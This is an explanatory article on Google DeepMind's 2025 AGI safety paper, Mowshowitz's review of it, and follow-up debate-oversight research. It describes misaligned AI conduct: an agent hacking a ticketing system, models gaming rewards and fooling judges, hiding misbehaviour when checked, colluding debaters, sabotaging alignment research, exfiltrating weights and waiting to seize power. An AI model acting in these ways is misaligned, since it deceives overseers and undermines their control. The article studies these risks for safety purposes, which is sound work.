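# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety and security

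## What did Google DeepMind publish, and what did Mowshowitz praise?

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds the Gemini AI models. On April 2, 2025, it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page paper on how it plans to keep much more capable future systems from doing severe harm. Its thirty authors include Rohin Shah, who heads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. They describe the paper as a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution", and expect to revise it as the field develops.

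Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a detailed newsletter on AI developments, reviewed the paper the same month. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz (2025) thanked Google for publishing a plan at all and praised much of the reasoning, but he doubted that the central methods would work on systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. For planning, the paper uses the stricter standard of a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper considers it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030.

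Google DeepMind defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but leaves the exact threshold open. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. The permanent destruction of humanity is well above it. Google DeepMind thinks society, not the company, should decide where the threshold lies between these two. Mowshowitz thought such a vague threshold would not work in a law but was fine in a document like this.

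### Four risk areas and a plan for two

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI could do such harm into four areas, grouping risks that call for similar remedies. A risk's area therefore depends mainly on who, if anyone, intends harm, and less on whether the damage comes through a cyberattack or a weapon.

Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that hold up to human checking, even though it knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" is meant broadly here, and includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has convinced it that a harmful act is good. In another example, from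 Dragan and colleagues, an AI asked to book movie tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

Mistakes are harms the system causes without realizing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over events as AI systems make more of the decisions.

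The areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) out of the company. The authors do not claim the list is complete, and they plan only for misuse and misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to keep severe harm from them unlikely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer is poorly placed to supply.

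Mowshowitz called the classification "kind of a taxonomy of fault" and thought it close to complete if one reads each area broadly. The gap he found is that a person who defers to an AI's advice a little more each year may end up worse off and with less control over their own life, even if nobody misuses the AI and it neither schemes nor makes mistakes. The paper classes such losses as structural risks, a category that suits harm to a whole society better than harm to one person. Still, he thought that solving the four areas would probably give people enough time to fix whatever the classification missed.

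To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If it finds them, it guards the weights against theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors for attempted abuse and can restrict access to vetted users. Testers then try to break these safeguards. This part of the plan already operates through the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. To prevent misalignment, the company first tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals. It uses AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone, a method called amplified oversight, and it extends the training to situations where the model fails. In case that training fails, the company would give the model narrow permissions and monitor it constantly, as it would an employee it did not trust. The paper also outlines how the evidence could support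 a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

### What the review praised

Mowshowitz begins by saying that, however good a plan is, writing it down and sharing it is better than keeping it private, and a private plan is better than no formal plan. He does not explain why, but his review illustrates one benefit of publishing, since many of his objections start from a passage in Google's document, sometimes one in which the authors had already raised the difficulty. He also admired how much work went into it, and said he could not have produced the document "in any sane amount of time".

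He especially appreciated the explicit assumptions. The authors assume that current methods will continue to drive progress, that nothing prevents AI from surpassing the human level, that powerful systems may or may not come soon, that AI may speed up AI research, and that capabilities will not leap suddenly. He accepted all but the last, which alarmed him. For most of the assumptions, the authors also state what follows for the plan, so a reader who rejects one can see which part of the plan depends on it. For instance, because powerful AI could arrive by 2030, they favor safeguards that fit today's training methods and that a company could put in place quickly, over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time.

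Mowshowitz also praised DeepMind for saying openly that it was leaving superintelligence, drift in a system's goals and AI that edits its own weights to later work. He disagreed with some of those choices, but he believed that anyone who defers a problem should be clear about it. He also thought it right for a company to name problems, such as governance, that it cannot solve alone.

Mowshowitz agreed most firmly with the rejection of "observe and mitigate" as an answer to severe harm. Shah and colleagues favor that strategy for most risks of a new technology. The developer releases the technology in stages, looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and then tightens safeguards against the ones that appear. Acting too early has downsides, and they cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But the strategy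 relies on learning from accidents, and even one accident involving severe harm may be too many. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because they couldn't safely test it.

This leaves a developer with what the authors call an evidence dilemma. It has to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the danger, but safeguards based on thin evidence are more likely to be unworkable, excessive or unnecessary, or even to backfire. If the developer waits for conclusive evidence of a severe harm, that evidence could be the disaster itself. The authors therefore work now on safeguards for risks where they can foresee how the necessary capability would arise. They defer the other risks until more evidence is available, trusting that AI will not improve in leaps too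 large to anticipate.

Mowshowitz said the case against waiting was obvious and wondered why so many people claim to disagree with it. He added his own reason for early work, which was that decisions that look beneficial today can put the world on a path where people lose the ability to steer, and that thinking about distant risks helps identify such paths.

### Does the plan bind Google?

None of this praise depends on Google doing what the paper describes, as a reader noted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. The reader accepted that the staff who write such documents do so in good faith, but said the documents never seem to recommend anything sharply at odds with building AI as fast as possible. The reader suspected that the company would ignore, amend or find a loophole in any plan that did stand in the way, and so saw the paper as non-binding public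 relations. Another commenter replied that the paper can matter anyway, because an official document from an AI company makes these risks respectable to governments that might otherwise dismiss them as science fiction. Open letters from prize-winning scientists, the commenter said, don't do this. The first reader agreed but still wanted to know whether the plan describes company policy.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch scorecard of companies' safety practices, was "quite happy" with the paper's content, judging by its extended abstract. But he thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on better plans from the safety team than on leadership's willingness to do "moderately costly things". He later added that he believed the same of Anthropic, a rival developer.

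Doubters could point to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this appeared to break pledges made to the White House in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. On April 2, the day the AGI paper came out, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes further and treats the release as a breach of the Seoul commitments.

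Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Kahn and Nolan quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before release. Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its promises was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would follow with the final version. Google labeled the model a "preview" at the time, and if a preview does not count as a release, the report was not yet due. But Google was already offering the model widely to American college students, which makes that a weak defense.

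Shah has since conceded much of what the LessWrong skeptic suspected, while arguing against seeking binding promises. Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on December 4, 2025, where Shah spoke for himself and not for Google. When Wiblin asked what the paper committed the company to, Shah said he was wary of the word and offered "planning to do" instead. His team's role is advisory, so Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule its advice against a launch. Shah does not regard the company as an adversary, but he made a point close to Stein-Perlman's when he said that it can take on only a few safety measures at a time, because each change to a model can disrupt a hundred other requirements.

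Shah objects to commitments partly because researchers' views change. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add writing on AI alignment to the training data so that models could help with alignment research. Now the prevailing view is that developers should filter it out, since it could teach a model to play the malicious AI or show it how to evade safeguards. A company that had bound itself to the older view would now be committed to a mistake. Shah also thinks that commitments don't hold. Anthropic used the word "commit" throughout the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's framework, and later removed much of that language.

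By contrast, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* criticized Google's first framework for stating aims without commitments and for not tying safeguards to test results in advance. Shah responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the modest wording gave the public a more accurate picture of what Google would do. That may well be true, but it gives an outsider who distrusts the company no reason to rely on the plan.

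Shah recommends auditors for that outside role. They would come from independent organizations, get substantial access, spend a long time on the details and publish their findings, probably with some redactions. When Wiblin compared this to central banks' supervision of commercial banks, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted. He was unsure that current politics would allow it, and suggested better scorecards in the meantime, naming Stein-Perlman's as his favorite. He warned that even a promise to share information with outsiders could backfire, because tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons produce dangerous knowledge that evaluators may not be able to protect. He also sees little need to run such tests before every launch, provided the company tested a recent model and set its alarm thresholds with a safety margin. A late report is still a problem,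 but on that view it is weak evidence that the model was untested.

Google's reporting had grown a great deal by late 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages. It covers independent external testing on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and has long sections on loss of control and the model's alignment. Comparing it with the six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro overstates the improvement somewhat, since Google had promised a fuller report on that model too. The timing was also better. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported on September 30 that Google was showing the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The report is dated October, and on October 13 Dragan and Popa (2026), who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, presented the company's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4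 Argon responsibly and safely*.

In April 2025, Google said it would publish a full report once per model family. Under that rule, Gemini 4 Carbon would not need its own report. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's general release on November 10 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Bankston worried about the rule because, he said, fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. Outside testers who probe a model have a narrower job than the auditors Shah described, who would also check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

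## Are the plan's assumptions and limits sound?

Shah and colleagues base their plan on five assumptions about how AGI will arrive, and Mowshowitz counted a sixth that they state elsewhere in the paper. He had few objections to the first four.

The first assumption is that AI will keep advancing through the current approach, in which developers apply more computing power and data to learning and search, and find algorithms that use both more efficiently. Mowshowitz found the defense of this "strong and convincing", though he would have been less sure. The assumption could fail if progress stalls, which would make much of the plan irrelevant but also remove much of the danger. It could also fail if a new approach takes over, in which case the authors say they would have to reconsider the plan fundamentally.

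Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the next three assumptions, which are that AI will not stop at the human level, that the date is uncertain but could fall before 2030, and that AI which automates research could set off a feedback loop. His one complaint was that the paper treats economists' forecasts too politely, many of which he considers absurd.

The case for the feedback loop includes some mathematics, which the authors take from Erdil and colleagues (2024). Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $I$ the research effort that goes into it. The model is

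$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and $\theta$ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to $A$. Growth is then hyperbolic whenever $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, so in the model $A$ goes to infinity in a finite time. Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for other fields, where the data are poorer, were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that such an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for.

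### What approximate continuity means

Shah and colleagues' fifth assumption is that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort grow, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary as all hell". It doesn't limit how fast capabilities may rise in calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years of work in one, AI could change enormously within months and the assumption would still hold, because research effort would have jumped too.

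Much of the plan depends on each model being only somewhat more capable than the last. If that holds, the company can test its safety methods as it goes and catch flaws that appear only at higher capability. It can also prepare for the next few steps up in scale and leave much stronger systems for later. For example, it could strengthen the sandboxes that confine a model before any model can copy its own weights out.

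Very fast progress would strain this approach even if continuity held, since people would have little time to react. DeepMind answers that AI would have to speed up safety research as well, so that each step in capability still gets enough thought. The reassurance from continuity therefore depends on the quality of that automated research.

Mowshowitz asked how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and said the answer was "not clear". DeepMind does give three tests. A sudden improvement is tolerable if it does not take a model from completely incapable to reliably capable at a task, if such surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the improvement stays within a narrow skill. The first test is fairly concrete, but the other two have no numbers, so his complaint is partly right.

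The paper's evidence that AI performance is predictable is strongest for broad averages. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments with a twentieth of its computing power. Owen (2024) was off by up to 20 points when projecting broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. Single tasks are even less predictable, but DeepMind found only a few cases of a model leaping from chance to above 90%. In the two cases described, the model used about ten times more training compute than its predecessor. DeepMind also cites research on other technologies, where large jumps are rare once many people are working to improve them.

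### Three objections to relying on it

Mowshowitz first objects that capabilities themselves may jump. He thought they already had, at least from the outside, with OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he expected larger jumps once AI speeds up AI research. A LessWrong commenter speaking for the paper replied that these examples are "firmly within our definition of continuity" and that the approach should handle larger jumps. The commenter added that a new release can look like a leap to users even when its developers saw steady progress, but granted that the continuity assumption could be wrong.

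That reply answers the objection by showing that progress can be "continuous" under this definition and still change the world a great deal between releases. For example, GPT-3 wrote passable paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass a bar exam. Another LessWrong commenter thought some form of the assumption was reasonably likely to hold, but not likely enough for a safety case to rely on it.

The second objection seems stronger. Even if capabilities grow smoothly, behavior and its effects may change suddenly, because a strategy that was hopeless at one level of skill can start to work at the next. Mowshowitz wrote that risk can build up gradually and then materialize all at once. Shah said in his 80,000 Hours interview that an AI that wanted power might do nothing suspicious until it could succeed. Its behavior would then change suddenly even though its abilities had grown smoothly. The paper calls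 threshold effects the best argument for future jumps in capabilities, but argues that their impact will probably be minimal because thresholds are common in other fields and discontinuous progress is rare. That argument addresses capabilities and leaves the objection about behavior mostly unanswered.

The third objection holds even if a jump is unlikely. Mowshowitz accepted that Google should mostly plan for gradual progress, but he wanted a plan for a huge leap to be in place before an experiment produced one. He saw the current plan as pressing a big red alarm button. He wanted strong commitments inside the company, made in advance, about who may press it, when they must, and what happens next, because the pressure not to press it will be intense. Shah distrusts promises of this kind. Shah and colleagues say that emergency efforts may handle some surprises but take too many resources to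 rely on in general. They also describe a surprise that needs no new model. Outsiders could find a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that no one had tested for safety.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Because the assumption is about inputs, an outsider testing it would need to know how much computing power and research effort went into each model, as well as how each release compares with the last.

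Test scores can also mislead, because a pass rate can jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a test requires a model to break into a company's network by completing 30 steps in a row, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 800 attempts. At 90% it will succeed about once in 24, and at 99% about three times in four. Shah and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks that give credit only for a completely correct answer.

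But they see limits to this defense. People usually care about the score that jumps, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the surprise. A company whose network has been breached gains little from learning that the attacker's skill at each step had risen gradually. Such a jump in a pass rate would therefore be good evidence for Mowshowitz's second objection, even though it would be weak evidence that general capabilities had jumped.

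### The assumption about centralized development

The sixth assumption is that dangerous capabilities will first appear in advanced models from large, centralized developers. The plan against misuse needs this because it works by controlling access. Shah and colleagues say it might fail if, for example, a dangerous capability came from combining several components that were each easy to reproduce. A malicious person could then rebuild whichever component carried the safeguards and leave the safeguards out.

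Mowshowitz did not dispute the assumption for now, but he noted that much of the plan also depends on centralized deployment, because if a malicious person can duplicate the system, "you're cooked". He saw behind this a further assumption that the world is on a path where safeguards remain practical.

By late 2026, the best models with openly downloadable weights were Chinese and trailed the strongest public models by some months. The plan's assumption about development still holds because large developers build these models, but its assumption about deployment fails because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. If the gap stays this small, restricting access to a dangerous capability may give society only months to prepare, unless the developers of open models also withhold it. The authors acknowledge more generally that an adversary can switch to a less secure system if only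 some developers adopt safeguards.

### What the plan leaves for later

DeepMind defers some risks, including goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. Better concepts might lead the system to reinterpret its goal, and safety training might then no longer apply. DeepMind argues that learning during use is still far too weak for this and that current architectures limit long chains of sequential reasoning. Mowshowitz suspected that DeepMind was "already wrong" about the timing, but he gave no evidence. The plan does cover goal misgeneralization, in which a new kind of situation leads the system to act on an unintended goal.

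Mowshowitz also wrote that the paper postpones recursive self-improvement, but that claim is too broad. DeepMind plans for AI that does research much as people do, including the risk that a misaligned system sabotages that research. It does postpone the important question of how to respond if automation speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research. It expects the two to accelerate at similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets.

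Mowshowitz was more worried by the focus on methods that fit today's models. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" recommends longer-term bets, such as formal methods, which aim at mathematical guarantees, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. It leaves them out because its focus is on safeguards that a company can apply at short notice. Mowshowitz thought it would be a major mistake if every developer reasoned this way. In his view, universities were too slow and short of resources to fill the gap, charities could fund only a limited amount, and Google was a great place for such work. This is a fair criticism of how the field divides its work, but a weaker criticism of the paper, which need not cover everything that Google funds.

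Structural risks are the largest omission. Mowshowitz argued that even if many superintelligent systems each served their users faithfully, competition among them would by default leave people with no decisions to make, and eventually no place to exist. In his view, people would need to solve alignment and then still design a stable arrangement that included them. He also wanted more on ordinary collective failures, such as a vast number of AI systems each doing a tiny amount of ecological damage that no one would notice on its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does argue that better alignment methods would at least let governments require models to follow rules that are hard to specify exactly.

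Mowshowitz also found gaps in the four risk areas. One is human error, where the AI does what the user meant but the user was wrong. He suggested that a prominent example had occurred on April 2, 2025, apparently meaning the tariffs President Trump announced that day. But the paper's definitions seem to cover most such cases. Harm the developer never intended counts as a mistake if the AI doesn't know the request will cause it, and as misalignment if the AI knows and goes ahead anyway. The remedies fit these cases less well, because making the AI more capable, which the authors recommend for preventing mistakes, helps only if the user listens to it.

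The other is the slow loss of agency, which he called the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story by Scott Alexander. In the story, a magical earring gives its wearer advice that is always good, and the wearer gradually stops making decisions. A reader of the review replied that at least two thirds of people run their lives badly and would gladly have such an adviser. The paper lists some harms to individuals under structural risks, such as a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work. But one person's dependence would fall far below the paper's threshold for severe harm, so such dependence would matter to this plan only if it became common, and then it would look much like gradual disempowerment.

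### Is the real plan to have AI do the work?

Mowshowitz's broadest claim was that the plan, like every company's, ultimately relies on bootstrapping, in which future AI does the "alignment homework". He recalled that people on LessWrong had once wanted above all to avoid giving AI this task, because a system would need to be very well aligned and understand nearly everything before anyone could trust it to do so. He thought that was still true, but that there were no practical alternatives left.

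Shah later disputed this description, at least for Google DeepMind. He compared AI-driven alignment research to hiring people more competent than he is. He wants to hire such people, knowing that some may be disruptive or produce work that only looks good. But he said it would be very misleading to describe his safety plan as "to hire people and have them do the work". As he remembered it, the paper's long section on misalignment hardly mentioned automated alignment research, if at all.

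Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's earlier focus on automating alignment research, and treat automation as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main aim. But they also write that if superintelligence is ever developed, "a key part of safety and security will be *bootstrapping*", in which aligned systems align their successors better than people could. The paper's section on misalignment also proposes training a special model, under heightened safety measures, to help with alignment research. So Mowshowitz is wrong about the systems the paper mainly covers and close to right about those it leaves for later.

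*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also explains that bootstrapping is demanding because it needs a model that sincerely tries to align the next one. Monitoring and restrictions might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do good research, and sabotage in novel research may be hard to detect.

One critic illustrated that danger by extending the hiring analogy to thousands of copies of a new employee who thinks fifty times faster than everyone else. If some of the copies are put in charge of recruitment and turn out to be bad hires, they will choose more like themselves. Shah answered that a chief executive is already in a similar position, that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and that developers have far more ways to shape and check an AI than a manager has with people. He added that he would be much more optimistic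 if AI were never going to be more powerful than that. The analogy therefore fits the next few years better than it fits superintelligence.

Shah's alternative is to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He put the usual horizon at three months to five years, in a part of the interview quoted by a commenter on *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, the LessWrong post of the transcript. If the company were unprepared for what it foresaw, it might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. The method depends heavily on continuity, because a forecast is useful only if the next problem resembles something visible today. Shah accepts that safety methods must at some point carry over from systems that could not take control to systems that could, but he considers that gap much smaller than the one between current models and superintelligence.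 He also told 80,000 Hours that success in aligning current models is little evidence about future ones, because current models do not yet pose the problems that first worried him.

Another critic objected that the paper gives no estimate of how likely its main research directions are to fail and no fallback if they do. Shah replied that people outside the AI safety community don't expect a plan to contain these, and that he almost never calls the paper a plan himself. He thought it would be misleading to say that Google DeepMind had no plan, but he didn't think someone who said so would be misinformed.

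## Could the plan train an aligned system more capable than its overseers?

Mowshowitz's doubts about the training plan begin with a disagreement over what misalignment is.

### What counts as misalignment

The paper's short definition does not explain what it means for a machine to cause harm "knowingly", so Shah and colleagues give a more exact one. A system's behavior is misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would reject. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, and so it must be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could detect the reason with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, even if the model cannot put the reason into words.

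For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody told it about, the joke is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. But if a lender's model rejects applicants because they belong to a minority group, the rejections are misaligned, because the reason is inside the model.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" traces misalignment to two sources. In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw in its goal, reward or training data. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. The agent that hacks a ticketing system to get movie seats could be an example of either. If training rewarded it for getting seats by any method, the reward was flawed. If training rewarded only proper purchases but never gave it a chance to hack, it could have learned to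 want seats by any means, because an agent with that goal would have scored just as well as one that wanted to buy them.

Mowshowitz considered a model misaligned if it changes the world in important ways for reasons its makers or users didn't intend, whether or not anyone is hurt. Flattery sometimes does harm, but he didn't think that settled whether it was misalignment. He also wanted more attention to what a system does and less to its internal reasons.

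Two footnotes in the paper narrow this disagreement. One limits the paper's scope to a subset of what other researchers call alignment, and the other explains how broadly the paper uses "knowingly". The paper also includes flattery and statistical bias among its examples of misalignment, so the two sides would classify many cases the same way. A plan to prevent severe harm can reasonably set harmless deviations aside, although a harmless deviation in today's model may be an early sign of a dangerous one later.

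Mowshowitz also worried that the paper treats alignment as the default, which fails only through faulty specification or goal misgeneralization. He granted that any failure can be described as a faulty specification, but called this "an accounting identity", because no finite set of rewards and examples captures everything people want. He added that a system might pick up an extra goal because it helps for a while and then keep it, or that the designers might choose the wrong goal. The extra goal could count as goal misgeneralization, but the plan has no remedy for designers who choose the wrong goal.

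The charge about defaults seems overstated. Shah and colleagues call specification gaming very common and hard to avoid, and they expect training to reward some sort of misaligned goal. They are much less sure that a model would develop undesirable long-term goals, which they rate between very unlikely and plausible. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he is optimistic partly because he expects companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most. He thinks a badly trained model would most likely learn to cheat for a high score within that time, while taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He knew of no argument that ruled out such a goal.

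### How the training would work

The plan starts with amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues want feedback as good as that of a human who understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

The developer then uses this feedback to train the model. Good oversight takes a lot of work, so the developer usually trains an AI judge to approximate it and score far more outputs than people could. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score well.

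The last step is robust training. A model can behave well in ordinary situations but badly in rare ones, so people and other AI systems search for inputs that make it fail, and the developer trains it on those too. Some inputs are almost impossible to produce. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only after seeing the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to compute. DeepMind suggests altering the model's internal activity so that it acts as if it had seen the factors.

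Among methods of amplified oversight, Google DeepMind plans to focus most on debate. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that deletes accounts nobody has used for a year, and the debate's judge cannot program. The model's program stores dates as text, with the day first, and sorts them alphabetically. On December 5, 2026, the cutoff is 05/12/2025. A customer who last logged in a month ago, on 02/11/2026, should keep their account. But "02" comes before "05" alphabetically, so the program treats that login as older than the cutoff and deletes the account.

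The judge would probably miss this flaw. A second copy of the model, rewarded for exposing flaws, tells the judge that the program will delete this customer's account. If the first copy denies it, the second can point to the line that compares the dates, or ask the judge to run the program on that one account. The judge can then see the error without knowing how to program, and the first copy loses. If the second copy had invented the flaw, the same test would have shown that the claim was false. Over many debates, the model should learn that correct code and honest criticism earn the most reward.

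### Detecting misalignment and removing it

Mowshowitz pointed out that this is mainly a plan to detect misalignment. Training the model to stop doing whatever the overseers catch is supposed to align it, but it could instead teach the model only to look aligned when someone is checking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that when bad behavior disappears during training, the model may have learned to hide it from the judge. They therefore say developers should generally check a model with different techniques from those used to train it.

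Mowshowitz also thought debate fell far below DeepMind's own standard. In the example, the judge learns that the program deletes the wrong account but not whether the model was careless or meant to sabotage the company. If the critic finds no flaw, the judge learns even less about the model's reasons. DeepMind says that some reasons may be statistical patterns that nobody can put into words, but it does not explain how debate would reveal them.

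On a strict reading, though, the standard only requires feedback *as good as* a fully informed person would give. The judge doesn't have to be fully informed, and a debate could lead to the right verdict without revealing every reason behind an output. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves open how often debate produces the right verdict in practice.

Mowshowitz doubted that the plan could reliably train an aligned system more capable than its overseers. Two copies of a model debating each other might collude, and judging a debate may not be much easier than doing the task itself, except in areas like chess, where the debaters can play out the game and see who wins. He suggested giving the overseer orders of magnitude more computing power than the model it oversees, an idea he had not found in the paper.

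Another critic said amplified oversight assumed alignment from the start, because someone would have to give the debaters the goal of finding the truth. Shah replied that debate is a game designed to make honesty a winning strategy, so the debaters only need to want to win. The judge still has to care about the truth. The critic accepted that assumption for a human judge but called it a "wild assumption" for an AI judge. When asked whether people would have to keep stopping an agent to hold debates, Shah said they could hold them afterwards. That works in training, where a penalty can follow the action. Once a model is in use, as Shah agreed, a later debate is an audit, and it may come too late to prevent harm.

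### What the theorems assume

The mathematical case for debate assumes that the judge is a computer with limited time that checks simple steps correctly, and that both debaters play as well as possible. Under these assumptions, debate can settle any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge follows only one line of argument, but each debater considers all the other lines when choosing its moves.

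The original version also gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) relaxed this requirement so that an honest debater with limited power can argue for the truth even against an opponent with unlimited power. Another refinement, cross-examination, lets a debater question an opponent that doesn't remember the rest of the debate. This catches debaters who contradict themselves between lines of argument.

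Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. That may not hold when a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into many plausible parts, only one of which is false. Neither side knows which part is false, so the honest debater can only guess. Shah also said that the best strategy in theory can differ from what reinforcement learning finds in practice.

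### Debate as a training method

Google DeepMind has since produced the strongest evidence that debate can improve training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. The judge read only the solution in the simple version, but in the debate version it also read a critique that the stronger model had learned to write. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favored it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

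Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key a developer would not know when to stop training.

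Oversight of this kind also produced a more accurate model, which is good evidence that it can do more than detect problems. But the judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself, so it was not hopelessly outmatched. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, although another round of debate made up for this.

The experiment also needed a limit on critique length, and limits of up to 150 words worked. Without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

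### Unskilled people overseeing skilled AI

Mowshowitz proposed testing the plan now with less skilled humans instead of waiting for smarter AI. People who had never learned to program would use AI help to judge code, and others would evaluate graduate-level economics or poetry. If they failed, there would be little reason to expect that experts could oversee superhuman systems.

Researchers already run tests of this kind, which they call sandwiching. In the version *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes, a non-expert supervises a model that can do the task but may not be aligned, and an expert then checks how well the supervision worked. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. In a close match to Mowshowitz's proposal, Rein (2024) had AI systems debate code before judges with no coding experience. Shah and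 colleagues cite this work and describe its findings as mostly negative.

A larger study with people was more encouraging. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments. The topics were ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups that used weighted voting after a debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

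Debate clearly helped these people, but guessing would have given 50%, so a single judge was still a poor overseer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges' results matter for the plan because AI judges would have to do most of the scoring.

A person and an AI can do well together even if the person can't oversee the AI, as results from ordinary AI assistance show. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge how tutors had praised students. People with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Those without tutoring experience gained by following the AI's advice, while experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right. Deferring to an AI improves accuracy only if the AI is usually right, and an overseer is supposed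 to find out whether it is.

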